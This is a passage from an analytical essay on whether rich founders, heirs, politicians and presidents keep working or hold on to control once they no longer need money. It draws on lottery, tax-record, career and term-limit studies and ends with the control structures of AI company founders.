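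The evidence is somewhat more consistent for older workers. Among lottery winners aged 62 to 64, an extra $100,000 raised the share who left work for at least a year by about 5 percentage points, from the 43 per cent who would have left anyway. In 1994, Joulfaian and Wilhelm found an effect of similar size for inheritances. But other studies of inheritances, and of gains on houses and shares, differ on the size of the effect and even its direction.

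The Carnegie conjecture is plausible, and the lottery results make it more so because they show that unexpected money reduces work even when it doesn't come from the recipient's parents. We can't tell from this evidence how many heirs to a billion dollars do no work.

### Would they have stayed without needing the pay?

It is tempting to say that if lottery winners keep working, then the persistence of founders needs no special explanation. The model that Cesarini and colleagues fitted to the Swedish winners shows why this is too quick. A person in the model chooses how much to spend and how many hours to work so as to get the most satisfaction over a lifetime, and the satisfaction from each year is

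β log(C − s) + (1 − β) log(H − h)

Here C is the year's consumption and s is a bare minimum of 20,000 kronor. H is the most hours anyone can work, set at 1,880 a year, and h is the hours worked. The weight β (beta), which the researchers estimated at 0.866, is the importance of consumption compared with free time. Hours of work appear only in the second term, where they reduce satisfaction. People in this model get only pay from a job, with no enjoyment of colleagues or pride in the work, so J is zero at best.

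Yet the model's winners keep working, and their earnings are fairly close to those of real winners. They still need the pay, because the prizes were small compared with a lifetime's needs. The average winner could expect about 4.7 million kronor from savings, earnings and pension over the rest of their life, so a million more added about 21 per cent.

A simplified version of the model, covering a single year and leaving out saving, gives an idea of how much money it would take for them to stop. If F is what a full-time job pays after tax and N is unearned income, the best choice is to earn

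βF − (1 − β)(N − s)

Each extra krona of unearned income reduces earnings by 1 − β, or about 0.13 kronor. With a full-time salary F of roughly 170,000 kronor, earnings reach zero when unearned income N is about 1.1 million kronor a year, six and a half times that salary. The largest monthly prize in the scratch-card lottery paid 50,000 kronor a month, or 600,000 a year. A winner of that prize who previously had no income besides their pay would still work nearly half their old hours.

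People therefore commonly keep working after a windfall of this size, and they don't need any special drive, or even a liking for the job, to do so. But founders with a billion dollars are so far past the stopping point that, under the same model, they would all retire immediately. Those who stay do so for J, and we can't learn from the lottery studies whether an ordinary person with a billion dollars would stay too.

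There are reasons to think that some would. A job also gives people company, a routine and something to say when asked what they do, and they don't need to be ambitious to value these. A cashier who wins enough to retire but comes back three days a week because the house is too quiet has a J above zero, though it might not last if something better came along. Company and routine are also relatively easy to find elsewhere, in a club or a family, or possibly from an AI companion.

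The studies also provide little evidence that money turns people into founders. Most American winners who started businesses started very small ones, and in Sweden a million kronor reduced income from self-employment by 7.7 per cent, a larger proportional fall than for wages. Most of these people had never wanted to run a large company, and a prize that might have paid for a car or part of a flat was unlikely to change that. Because of the selection effect, founders could respond to a fortune quite differently, so researchers have to follow founders themselves to find out.

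## Records of founders and the very rich, and whom they miss

Tax returns show what rich people earn, but not how many of them still work. The owner of a car dealership, for example, receives its profits whether or not she runs it. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) partly addressed this problem in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* by looking at what happened to American businesses when their owners died or retired.

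### Business owners in American tax records

The study linked 11 million "pass-through" businesses to their owners for the years 2001 to 2014. It could do this because the profits of such businesses go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. In 2014, 84 per cent of taxpayers in the top 0.1 per cent by income received some pass-through profit. Few of these taxpayers are famous. A typical firm owned by someone in this group is a regional business with $20 million in sales and 100 employees, such as a car dealer or a drinks distributor.

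Smith and colleagues found 765 firms in which an owner with an income above $1 million had died before age 65. They compared each firm with others in the same industry that had similar sales and living owners of similar age and income. Profits in the two groups had moved together before the death, but then fell immediately in the firms that had lost an owner and stayed down. Four years later, these firms' annual profit was lower by about $20,600 per worker employed before the death. Profit in the comparison firms averaged $38,400 per worker.

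That is a fall of 54 per cent. But the owners who died held on average only 66 per cent of their firms. The researchers therefore divided 54 by 0.66 to estimate the effect of losing a sole owner, and got a fall of 82 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from about 36 per cent to more than 100 per cent of profit.

They got almost the same result, 83 per cent, for 5,312 firms whose owners had retired. Tax returns don't record retirement, so they inferred it when a firm had paid wages to at least one owner for four years running and then to no owner for two. Retirements are weaker evidence than deaths, because an owner may retire when she expects the firm to do worse.

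A fall in profits after an owner dies is better evidence of engagement than long hours are, because the death of an owner who only signed papers should change very little. But the 82 per cent fall probably overstates how much these owners did. Many took their pay as profit for tax reasons, whereas a hired manager takes a salary, which lowers the firm's profit even if she does the job equally well. Some owners may also have contributed mainly their reputation or connections, which takes little time.

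When the owner died at 75 or older, profits did not measurably fall, though the estimate is imprecise and allows for a drop of up to about a third. These people owned a large part of a firm and had incomes above $1 million, yet most of them seem to have stopped mattering much to its profits. Warren Buffett, still running Berkshire at 95, was evidently unusual. Some of these owners may have been ill for years and others may have trained good successors, so comfort is not necessarily the reason.

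Only 7 per cent of owners in the top 0.1 per cent reported that all their pass-through income was passive, meaning that they took no material part in running any of their businesses. The other 93 per cent may not all work, because the tax rules reward owners who report themselves as active. The count also leaves out very rich people who no longer own a business. Someone who sold her business and bought bonds would appear instead among the people who live mainly on interest, rent and similar income. Among million-dollar earners, 56 per cent of that group are over 60, compared with 28 per cent of those who live mainly on pass-through profits. We would expect this pattern if many owners sell their businesses as they get older, though some of the older group presumably inherited their money.

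The records also miss most founders of large technology companies, because the rules for pass-through businesses largely exclude publicly traded firms and start-ups funded by venture capital.

### The same hours as everyone else

Another way to find out how much rich people work is to ask them. Smeets, Whillans and colleagues did this in the Netherlands for *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (2020). Their first study compared 863 affluent people with 1,232 members of the general population, and their second compared 690 with 306. The rich worked as much as everyone else but used their free time differently. In the first study, millionaires spent more of it on active leisure, such as exercise and volunteering, and less on passive leisure, such as television.

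This is mildly reassuring about absorption, because television is a fair example of entertainment that takes no effort. But almost anyone can afford television, so a preference for exercise over watching it is little evidence of how people respond to pleasures that only the rich can afford. A millionaire may also own little more than a good house and a pension, and so still need a salary. PsyPost's *Millionaires are happier in part because they engage in less passive* reports the researchers' caution that the rich and the rest could differ more in countries with greater inequality.

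The equal hours are hard to interpret because an average can combine people who work 60 hours a week with people who don't work at all. It can also hide a large effect of wealth. Suppose a group of founders worked 70 hours a week before they got rich and 40 afterwards, while everyone else works 40. A survey taken afterwards would show no difference, even though getting rich had cut the founders' hours by more than 40 per cent. Selection hides the change because these founders worked unusually long hours to begin with.

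There is good evidence that founders stand out before they get rich. In *Failing Just Fine*, Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues (2022) studied the résumés of founders who had raised venture capital. They measured a job's seniority by how many years after college the median person takes to reach it, so a software engineer scores 2 and a chief executive 16. They compared the founders with people who had attended similar colleges and started in equally senior jobs in the same industry. Just before starting their companies, the founders held jobs that were 4 to 4.5 years more senior than those of the comparison group.

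Smith and colleagues also found that founders who were already top earners before starting a firm had higher profit per worker in its fifth year. Neither measure isolates drive, since talent and connections also get people promoted. But both findings suggest that researchers should compare founders after they make a fortune with the same founders beforehand, or with equally driven people who never made one.

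### What founders do after a sale

People in the software business tend to think that founders who sell their companies will go back to work. In Practical Founders' *Most SaaS Founders Do It Again After a Successful Exit*, an industry writer claims that he knows hundreds of successful founders who sold their companies, and that more than 80 per cent of them start something else. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription.) One founder he cites retired at 37 to spend time with his family, then started another company.

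A founder who starts another company has more reason than one who retires to talk to someone who writes about founders and interviews them on a podcast. The writer probably hears about most of the returns and loses touch with many of the people who stopped, so his 80 per cent is likely to be too high even if he has counted honestly.

The résumés are a better source. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues matched 28,738 founders to their profiles on a professional networking site. They counted a company as successful if it had gone public or sold for more than its investors had put in. Among founders of successful companies, 87 per cent listed a later job on their profiles, compared with 86 per cent of founders of failed ones.

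There is no gap between those two figures. We might expect one if success made founders stop working, because founders of failed companies are more likely to need a salary. But the test is not very sensitive. A company that raised $50 million and sold for $60 million counts as successful, though its founder may have received little after the investors took their share. Even if one successful founder in ten had become rich enough never to work again, and half of those had stopped, the figure for successful founders would have dropped by less than 5 points, which better job offers to them could easily hide.

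It is also unclear how much work a "later job" involves. Chief executive was the most common title among the first jobs that founders took after leaving, at 12.5 per cent, while advisers, advisory board members and mentors made up about 3 per cent. "Director" and "chairman" can mean a great deal of work or very little. These figures cover founders of all kinds, and only their first job after leaving, so they neither refute nor support the claim that 80 per cent of successful founders start again, even though 80 and 87 are close.

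The researchers could match only about half of their roughly 55,000 founders to profiles. The matched founders looked similar to the rest on the characteristics the researchers could check, but these would not reveal whether someone had retired and never made a profile. If half the successful founders were also missing, and none of those missing ever worked again, the true share with a later job would be about 45 per cent instead of 87. That worst case is surely too pessimistic. There is also an error in the other direction, because profiles show no later job for founders who never left the successful company or who stopped updating their profiles.

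Government registers include people who don't fill in profiles. Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson (2022), in *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship*, used Belgian social security records to follow employees who left their jobs between 2004 and 2016 to work only for themselves. At the end, about 65 per cent were still self-employed, about 30 per cent had gone back to being employees, and the other 5 per cent had given up self-employment without taking a job.

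The study focuses on 16,542 people who returned to wage work with a new employer. Five years later they were earning about 27 per cent less than expected from their earlier careers. Mahieu and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of the gap to shorter hours and the rest to lower hourly pay, although by the fifth year each accounted for about half.

The shorter hours appear to have been a choice. Former entrepreneurs were more likely to work part-time, to keep a business on the side and to change jobs often. These differences account for almost all of the gap in hours but none of the gap in hourly pay. If employers had forced them into worse jobs, we would expect these differences to account for some of the lower pay too. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since some people work part-time because nobody offers them anything else.

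Even if they chose shorter hours, they may not have worked less in total. Almost 60 per cent were still registered as self-employed when they took a job, and the records count only the hours they worked for an employer. A caterer who took a three-day office job and still catered weddings at the weekend would appear in the records as working only three days a week.

Few of these people were rich. A year after returning to employment they earned an average of €5,455 a quarter, so most of them needed the money, and we can't learn from them how a fortune affects a founder. They do show that someone who once ran a business won't necessarily keep wanting to work long hours. The 65 per cent who stayed self-employed may well have had a stronger appetite for long hours, but the study covers only people who returned.

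### People who drop out of sight

Selection happens before people get rich. Survivorship bias arises later, when some of them stop working and observers lose sight of them.

The best-known list of the very rich is the Forbes 400, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the wealthiest Americans. Kendzia, Neville and Gadgil (2025), in *Built, Not Born*, studied the 100 richest people on it whom Forbes considers self-made, and found that 89 per cent had received little or no family funding. But they chose these people by a score that indicates minimal inherited wealth, so we can't use the 89 per cent to estimate what share of great fortunes are self-made.

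Kendzia and colleagues also scored each person on "innovation", meaning patents and companies founded, and this score had the strongest correlation with wealth. Founding companies may have made these people rich, or being rich may have let them found more companies. Everyone in the study was a billionaire, so it can't show how many people with equally good degrees and as many patents never became billionaires. It also doesn't record who was still working.

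Retiring does not remove anyone from the Forbes 400. People drop off when other fortunes overtake theirs, which can happen after a bad investment, a divorce, a large gift or a death. Retirement has a slower effect. Suppose the fortune needed to get on the list grows by 8 per cent a year, while a retired founder's savings grow by 4 per cent after tax, spending and gifts. If she starts with twice the necessary fortune, she will drop off after about 18 years, long after newspapers have stopped writing about her. A count of departures would be a poor measure of how many rich people stop working, because it would also include people who kept working and went bankrupt.

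The larger distortion comes from omitting people who stop working before they reach such a list. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 founders each have $100 million, enough for any comfort they could want.

- 400 continue working. One in 20 of them becomes a billionaire, which makes 20 people.
- 600 stop. One in 300 of them becomes a billionaire anyway, through lucky investments or shares they kept, which makes 2 people.

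A journalist who looks at the 22 billionaires finds that 20 of them, or 91 per cent, kept working, and she might reasonably write that the very rich hardly ever retire. But only 40 per cent of the founders kept working when they could have stopped. She has no reason to interview the 600 who stopped, almost all of whom are living quietly on $100 million.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the share of founders who continue, a the chance that a founder who continues becomes a billionaire, and b the chance for one who stops. Then

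share of billionaires who kept working = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

To work backwards from the list to the founders, we need to know how many times larger a is than b. In the example it is 15 times larger. If the journalist's list is 91 per cent workers, the share of founders who really continued could be almost anything:

| How many times likelier a founder who continues is to become a billionaire | Share of founders who continued |
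|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 91% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 50 | 17% |

Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is probably well above 1. To become a billionaire, a founder who retires and spreads her $100 million over ordinary investments needs them to grow tenfold, which takes 34 years at 7 per cent a year. A founder who stays usually keeps most of her money in one company, which is how people turn a large fortune into an enormous one or lose it. But a founder can also leave the job, keep her shares and become a billionaire through her successors' work, which would lower the ratio.

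So we can't tell from a list of billionaires who work whether most rich founders kept working or stopped. To find out, researchers would have to pick founders when they became rich and follow all of them, including those who never made the news again.

### Heirs

Heirs did not have to earn their fortunes, so comparing them with founders can roughly separate the effect of being rich from the drive that makes people rich. This comparison is relevant to the disagreement between Russell, who thought that competition brings unusual people to the top, and Carroll, who suspected that the rich are mostly ordinary people with more money. If Russell is right about business as well as politics, heirs should be less inclined than founders to keep building.

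Kendzia and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by the bank UBS and the accounting firm PwC, which found that 62 per cent of people who had inherited a family business had started a new venture, compared with 42 per cent of those who had inherited financial assets instead. So large inheritances lead some people to stop working, but not everyone.

The figures count new ventures, so they are less useful for finding out how many heirs work. They leave out an heir who becomes a surgeon but include one who buys a vineyard and rarely visits it. We also lack a comparable figure for founders. Among successful founders, 87 per cent listed a later job of any kind, but that is a much easier test to pass than starting a new venture.

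The gap between 62 and 42 per cent suggests that how people become heirs matters. A child who inherits a business has often grown up around it, and parents with several children may leave the company to the one who wants to run it. That choice also selects for interest in business, though less strongly than having to build the company does, whereas an heir to a share portfolio needs no such interest.

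Tax records can make heirs look more active than they are. Smith and colleagues point out that some people may draw a salary or a share of profits from a family firm to avoid estate tax, while contributing little. To see how common this might be, they looked at top earners aged 32 to 34 and found that over 75 per cent had parents outside the richest 1 per cent, so most were probably not living on family money. But up to a quarter had parents in the richest 1 per cent, far more than if parents' income made no difference.

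Comparing founders with heirs can't fully settle the dispute between Russell and Carroll, because heirs differ from founders in more than how they got their money. One heir may be lazy because of thirty years of comfort rather than because she never had to pass a test, and another may work hard because she inherited her mother's temperament.

### When selection is reassuring

Defenders of the reassuring view can accept all of this and reply that selection supports their view. If most founders stop when they get rich, the ones who remain in charge are those who don't. In the invented example, 20 of the 22 billionaires had kept working, so a controller chosen at random from them would probably be someone who had. It would not matter that 600 founders had stopped, or whether money weakens the drive of ordinary people, because none of these people would be in charge.

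This reply is good but limited, and it corrects a mistake that critics of the argument can make. Which figure to use depends on how the controller got the job. The 40 per cent applies to a founder who has just become rich, and the 91 per cent to someone from the list.

The reply holds only if the controller has already been rich enough to stop and has chosen not to. Many people work hard for ten years to make a fortune, which shows only that they wanted one. If a company's value rises so fast that its founder goes from a salary to several billion dollars in a couple of years, she has had little chance so far to get bored with leisure or find out whether she misses work. For now she is more like one of the 1,000 founders than one of the 22 billionaires.

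It also holds only while people who have passed this test fill the post. Shareholders can appoint a manager who has never been rich, a founder can leave control to a son, and a government can take over a project and put an official in charge. These successors have all come through some kind of competition, but it may not have removed people who would rather be comfortable. People who passed the test may also change. The owners who died after 75, for example, had presumably been important to their firms at some point.

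The protection the filter gives also depends on the number of controllers. If five people from the invented list each controlled a powerful system, and one stopping did not affect whether the others did, the chance that all five were still working would be only about 62 per cent.

Finally, the filter has to test people against the right temptation, and so far it has tested them only against the comforts that $100 million can buy. The founder in the earlier example who turned down the beach would pass, but she would still leave for a good enough substitute for her job. No founder has yet been offered such a substitute, so those who would accept one are still among the people in charge.

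## Founders and politicians who give up money or leisure to keep control

How good a substitute for work would have to be depends on what people get from working, and asking them isn't a reliable way to find out. A founder who says she stays for the mission may well mean it, but she may also enjoy giving orders or watching her fortune grow. Her conduct often doesn't show which of these motives keeps her there either, because keeping the company satisfies all three.

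Choices are more informative when they involve giving up a known sum of money. If a founder turns down an extra $5 million to remain chief executive, something about the job other than money is worth at least $5 million to her. Economists call this a revealed preference because we infer it from what she chose. The inference gives only a minimum value, and it doesn't show which part of the job she valued.

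### Control and the value of a company

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, argues that start-up founders face a choice between money and control from the beginning. A new company rarely has the money, skills and contacts it needs to grow. Experienced managers and venture capitalists can supply them, but in return they want shares and a say in how the company is run.

One of his examples is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Cirne raised two large rounds of investment and gave the investors three of the five seats on the board. The board then replaced him with a professional chief executive, who led the company to a $375 million sale in 2006. Cirne admitted he could never have done this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he started without co-founders, used his own money for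 as long as he could, and kept control of the board and the job of chief executive.

Cirne gave up control once and chose to keep it the second time, which is good evidence that he valued it. It is less clear whether he lost any money by doing so, since New Relic eventually sold for $6.5 billion.

Wasserman surveyed 6,130 American start-ups in technology and the life sciences between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. About half the companies earned the first point, but only a fifth earned the second. He compared these scores with what investors thought each company was worth at its latest round of financing, not counting the money they were putting in.

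Companies with higher scores were worth less. Wasserman finds that a company is worth 17.1 per cent more for each point the founder gives up when he follows the same companies over time, and 22.0 per cent more when he includes every company. Expressed as the loss from keeping a point, these differences are 14.6 and 18.0 per cent. The figures below apply the 14.6 per cent loss for each point to a company that would be worth $20 million with neither form of control.

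| What the founders keep | Estimated value of the company |
|---|---|
| Neither the top job nor the board | $20.0 million |
| One of the two | $16.6 million |
| Both | $14.7 million |

The second step is less certain because its margin of error barely includes zero. Wasserman got the same overall result when he looked at the top job and the board separately, so neither form of control accounts for the whole difference.

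These founders may have given up nothing, since a company with a poor product attracts few investors and its founder may keep control of the board because nobody else wants a seat on it. To address this, Wasserman mainly compared each company with itself in another year, which he could do for the 49 per cent that took the survey more than once. A permanent weakness, such as a bad idea, would affect both years and cancel out. He also compared companies with comparable founders, industries and locations, and again got similar results.

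Neither method accounts for changes within a company. If a product suddenly starts to sell, the company becomes more valuable and investors come in and ask for board seats, all within a year or two. Wasserman says his tests don't assume that cause runs in one direction. He found no clear trade-off in companies two years old or younger, and says this is because founders are often the best people to run a company while it is still developing its product. But investors have also had little time to learn which of these companies are weak, so the objection explains this result too.

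Another problem is that he measured the value of the whole company, while a founder who cares about money cares about the value of her own shares. Suppose she keeps both forms of control and owns 60 per cent of the $14.7 million company. Her stake is worth $8.8 million. If she had brought in investors and ended up with 40 per cent of the $20 million company, she would have $8 million. Giving up control would have made her richer only if she had kept more than 44 per cent of the larger company. So some founders who keep control of a smaller company may be making a sound financial choice.

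There is other evidence that people will accept less money to run their own business. Wasserman cites a 2000 study by Barton Hamilton, which found that self-employed people typically earned less than employees, both at first and over time. Self-employed people under-report their income, but correcting for this only narrows the gap. MIT graduates who had started technology companies said in surveys that independence and challenge mattered more to them than financial gain.

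Someone who values independence, though, may want to avoid taking orders without wanting power over others. This difference matters once a founder is rich. If she kept her board seats only to stop investors from telling her what to do, she can get the same freedom by selling her shares and retiring.

### Founders who leave when they lose power

If founders mainly want to direct events, they should be more willing to leave once they can no longer do so, even if they could keep a salary and a respectable title. *Should I Stay Or Should I Go?* (Souitaris, Zerbinati and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 313 founders of 177 British companies that listed on the London Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2010. A listing is a good time to study this because founders can then easily sell their shares, and they can decide separately whether to keep working.

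Founders with less power over the company were more likely to sell their shares and leave. Power here meant the ability to get one's way, which can come from a formal position, ownership, expertise or prestige. Power was less strongly related to partial exits, in which the founder kept either the job or the shares.

The less powerful founders may have been pushed out, but Souitaris and colleagues think this is rare, because investors usually want a replaced founder to stay in some role and worry about how a public ousting would look. To test the cause more directly, they asked 181 entrepreneurial decision-makers to imagine being founders at the time of a listing, and randomly gave them either a lot of power or little. Those with little power were more likely to choose to leave. A second experiment, with 190 managers, suggested that frustration was the reason. Participants gave up nothing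 real by choosing to leave, so these experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Interviews with real founders suggest that even the desire for control is partly about money. One told the researchers that entrepreneurs fear losing the ability to make decisions that affect their own wealth, and that when this happens they would rather "pack their bags and make their own decisions somewhere else".

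Souitaris and colleagues' result suggests that many founders place little value on a title without authority. But the result depends on founders noticing that they have lost authority, because a founder who believed her decisions still counted would have no reason to feel frustrated.

### What a seat in Congress is worth beyond its pay

Politicians are easier to study in one respect, because members of the same chamber get roughly the same pay. In *A Political Economy Model of Congressional Careers* (2004), Diermeier, Keane and Merlo assumed that politicians choose between careers by comparing what they expect to get from each. In *Money, Political Ambition, and the Career Decisions of Politicians* (2007), Keane and Merlo used the same model to predict how members of Congress would react to lower pay, term limits and other changes.

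In outline, the model divides a career into two-year periods. At the end of each one, a member of the House of Representatives can run again, run for the Senate if a seat is available, take another job, or retire.

1. Records of former members show what people of similar age, education and experience earned after leaving.
2. Election results show how likely a member is to win again, given the state of the district, any scandal, and so on.
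3. These figures give the expected income from each choice.
4. If members stay more often than the income alone would predict, the model adds a non-monetary value to holding office, and adjusts it until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

A simplified example shows how a decision can reveal a number. Suppose Congress pays S, another job pays W, and a member who runs and loses will find a job paying L. Let p be the chance of winning and N the yearly value of office apart from pay. If we ignore everything after the next term, she runs when

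p(S + N) + (1 − p)L > W

Suppose a member of Congress earns $120,000 and is offered another job that pays $170,000. She has a 90 per cent chance of re-election and could earn $150,000 if she lost. She will run only if N, the dollar value she places on holding office beyond the salary, is above about $52,000. A colleague in the same position is offered $200,000 and leaves, which means his N is below about $86,000. If they value office equally, N is between $52,000 and $86,000. Thousands of real decisions narrow the range further.

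The calculation also has to include the future benefits of another term. Keane and Merlo report that an additional term raises a member's later pay in the private sector by an average of 2.4 per cent for the House and 5.2 per cent for the Senate. It may also bring a seat on an important committee or a chance at higher office. If the model left out these benefits, we might think members stayed because they loved politics when they stayed to earn more later. The model includes them by starting with the last period in which anyone could serve, when there is no political future to consider, and working backwards.

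Between 1947 and 1994 the average salary in Congress was about $120,000 a year, in 1995 dollars. Beyond that salary, holding office was worth over $200,000 a year to a senator, but only about $30,000 to a representative. Some members, classed as "achievers", also cared about passing important laws. Passing one was worth about $350,000 to an achiever in the House, nearly twelve times the yearly value of holding the seat, excluding salary.

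These are large sums, but pay mattered too. Keane and Merlo predict that cutting it by 20 per cent would shorten the average congressional career by 14 per cent. They now say the earlier study was wrong to conclude that pay made little difference, because it looked at too few outcomes. A pay cut would not drive out achievers more than other members, but a ban on private-sector jobs after Congress would drive out more of the other members than achievers. This suggests that some members see the seat partly as a route to a better-paid job.

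In 1992, many House members had one last chance to leave with a large payment. A separate study of that choice provides a check on the model. The researchers say the two sets of estimates of what a seat is worth are in the same range.

The non-monetary value is whatever remains after the researchers count the money they know about, so the estimate will be too high if politicians have other income that depends on office. *The Perks of Being a Lawmaker* cites Marco Rubio, whose income rose by $90,000 when he became Speaker of the Florida House in 2007, as a law firm doubled his salary and a university gave him a part-time teaching job. State legislatures have different rules on outside work from Congress, but his case shows how hard it can be to find all the income that comes with office.

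The remainder also combines motives that would respond very differently to a substitute. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which Keane and Merlo quote, Max Weber said that people who live "for" politics either enjoy possessing power or find meaning in serving a cause. Either motive would appear in the model as a higher N. The model comes closest to separating them through the value that achievers place on laws, but a law can also bring its author fame.

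### Presidents who try to stay

Presidents at the end of their last permitted term can retire, usually in comfort, or use up money, favours and reputation trying to stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's final term was due to expire.

Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to get round term limits, about a quarter of the 234 occasions, and 67 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The share of occasions with an attempt is one-third if they count only presidents who reached the end of their terms, and that figure rises to about half when they leave out the strongest democracies. In six of the 60 attempts, the person who stood to gain was a former or future president instead of the one in office.

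| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 100% |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Popular resistance usually stopped the attempts that failed, and some of those attempts led to serious damage. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments.

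Some presidents want to stay in office but don't try. Versteeg and colleagues counted an attempt only if the president took a concrete step or a serious proposal caused unrest. They therefore counted Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as leaving on time, although he admitted that he would have liked to stay and did nothing only because he knew it wouldn't work. They put Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil in the same category because he publicly rejected his supporters' proposal for a third consecutive term. The share of presidents who would stay if they could do so safely is therefore probably higher than the quarter who tried.

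Installing a controllable successor is the method that best separates power from status, because the president gives up the title and the ceremonies in the hope of continuing to make the decisions. Vladimir Putin did this in 2008, when he became prime minister and Dmitry Medvedev became president of Russia. Versteeg and colleagues describe Putin as being in full control during those years. He took the presidency back in 2012, which might mean that he also wanted the title, or that he doubted the arrangement would stay safe for much longer. Four of the six presidents who tried this method failed, so perhaps others would have gladly given up the title if they could have trusted anyone to hold it for them.

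Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after sitting out a term than one that bans them for life. This would make sense if they want power and are willing to wait a few years for it. It would also make sense if they want protection, because prosecutors may hesitate to charge someone who could soon be president again.

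### Other reasons to hold on

Fear of prosecution is the strongest alternative to the power motive in explaining why presidents stay in office. A president who has stolen public money or ordered killings may not be able to retire comfortably. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia supported a campaign to let him serve a third term, but gave up in 2001 when it looked likely to fail. After he left office, parliament lifted his immunity and prosecutors charged him with corruption, even though he had chosen his successor. A court later acquitted him. A president who watched this happen could reasonably decide to stay in office whether he enjoyed it or not.

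Term-limit records alone don't show how common this fear is. It would help to compare presidents who could count on immunity with otherwise similar ones who couldn't. If both groups tried equally often to stay in office, fear would look less important. A frightened president is also a poor example of someone who prefers work to ease, because he can't retire in comfort. His motive is closer to the insecurity Hobbes described than to a love of ruling.

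Some leaders say they stay because people need them. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Versteeg and colleagues describe him as highly popular after years of recovery and stability, so the demand may well have been real. But prominent members of his party had called for the change, and it is hard to know how freely people sign petitions in an authoritarian country. Even if all the signatures were sincere, they would only show that his supporters wanted him to stay, and he might have had his own reasons for agreeing.

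Followers can keep a leader in power for less generous reasons. Ministers, governors and relatives may lose their jobs when the president goes, and some may face charges. A president who would happily retire might stay on out of loyalty to them. Founders can feel the same loyalty to early employees, and Wasserman mentions attachment to them as one reason a founder may run a growing company badly.

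A leader may also stay on because they sincerely believe that nobody else can do the job, and the fall in profits after the deaths of American business owners suggests that this is sometimes true. But a leader who has been in charge for twenty years has had time to train a successor. If every promising deputy has left or been sacked, the leader's own choices are part of the reason why no successor exists.

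A leader who stays in charge out of duty or loyalty would have the same reason to refuse a pleasant simulation of ruling as someone with Weber's calling, but one who stays because they are afraid might gladly accept anything that offered real safety. We would need to know a leader's motive before predicting what would tempt them to give up control.

### The people who run AI companies

Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each while those of most other investors carry one. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold the same kind of shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and together have had a majority of the votes for years. When Google went public in 2004, they told investors that this share structure would protect the company's independence and let it plan for the long term.

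Shares of this kind largely remove the trade-off faced by the founders Wasserman studied. Zuckerberg could raise billions from investors without giving them control of the board. His voting shares are therefore evidence that he wanted control, but we cannot tell from them how much money he would have given up for it.

In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives. This would eventually have ended his voting majority, so the company proposed issuing new shares with no votes, which would let him give away most of the fortune and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his giving and keep control for many years without the new shares. He was evidently more willing to part with the money than with the votes.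 The episode doesn't show why he wanted the votes, and he may well have believed that the company would do better under him.

Brin returned to work at Google even though he could keep control without it. He stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and later said he had felt himself "spiraling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). In 2023 he was coming in three or four days a week, and by February 2025 he was recommending 60-hour weeks to staff. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" and that Page was involved more strategically. Brin and Page control the company Hassabis works for, so he is unlikely to criticize their involvement in public.

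Brin kept his votes while he was away from Google, so he didn't need to return to have power over the company. His own account suggests that he missed the activity, a motive that differs from wanting power and is perhaps easier to satisfy in some other way. His absence also shows that a person can keep formal control over a leading AI company for several years while giving it much less attention.

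Hassabis and his co-founders made the opposite trade from Cirne's second one when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, giving up ownership for money and computing power. Hassabis usually describes his aim as scientific, and told Fortune that AI would help to solve the energy crisis and transform medicine. In the same interview he said that Google had to disrupt its own business before someone else did. Science and winning can both be real motives, and for now both are reasons to work long hours.

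The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left OpenAI and say they did so largely over safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it will be good evidence that they aren't working mainly to get richer. It will be weaker evidence that they would make a sacrifice they would notice, because a founder with $5 billion would still have $1 billion, enough to buy any comfort now on sale.

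The pledge also doesn't cover control. Anthropic's corporate structure is more relevant, because it lets a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company choose a majority of the board. Founders who wanted only to keep control would have had little reason to create the trust. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement, and nobody outside the company knows how the founders would react if directors chosen by the trust tried to replace a founder.

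The fullest record of AI founders arguing about control comes from OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2017 its leaders thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company to raise it. In emails that OpenAI and the courts later made public, Elon Musk asked for clear control at the start, though he said this would change quickly as the board grew.

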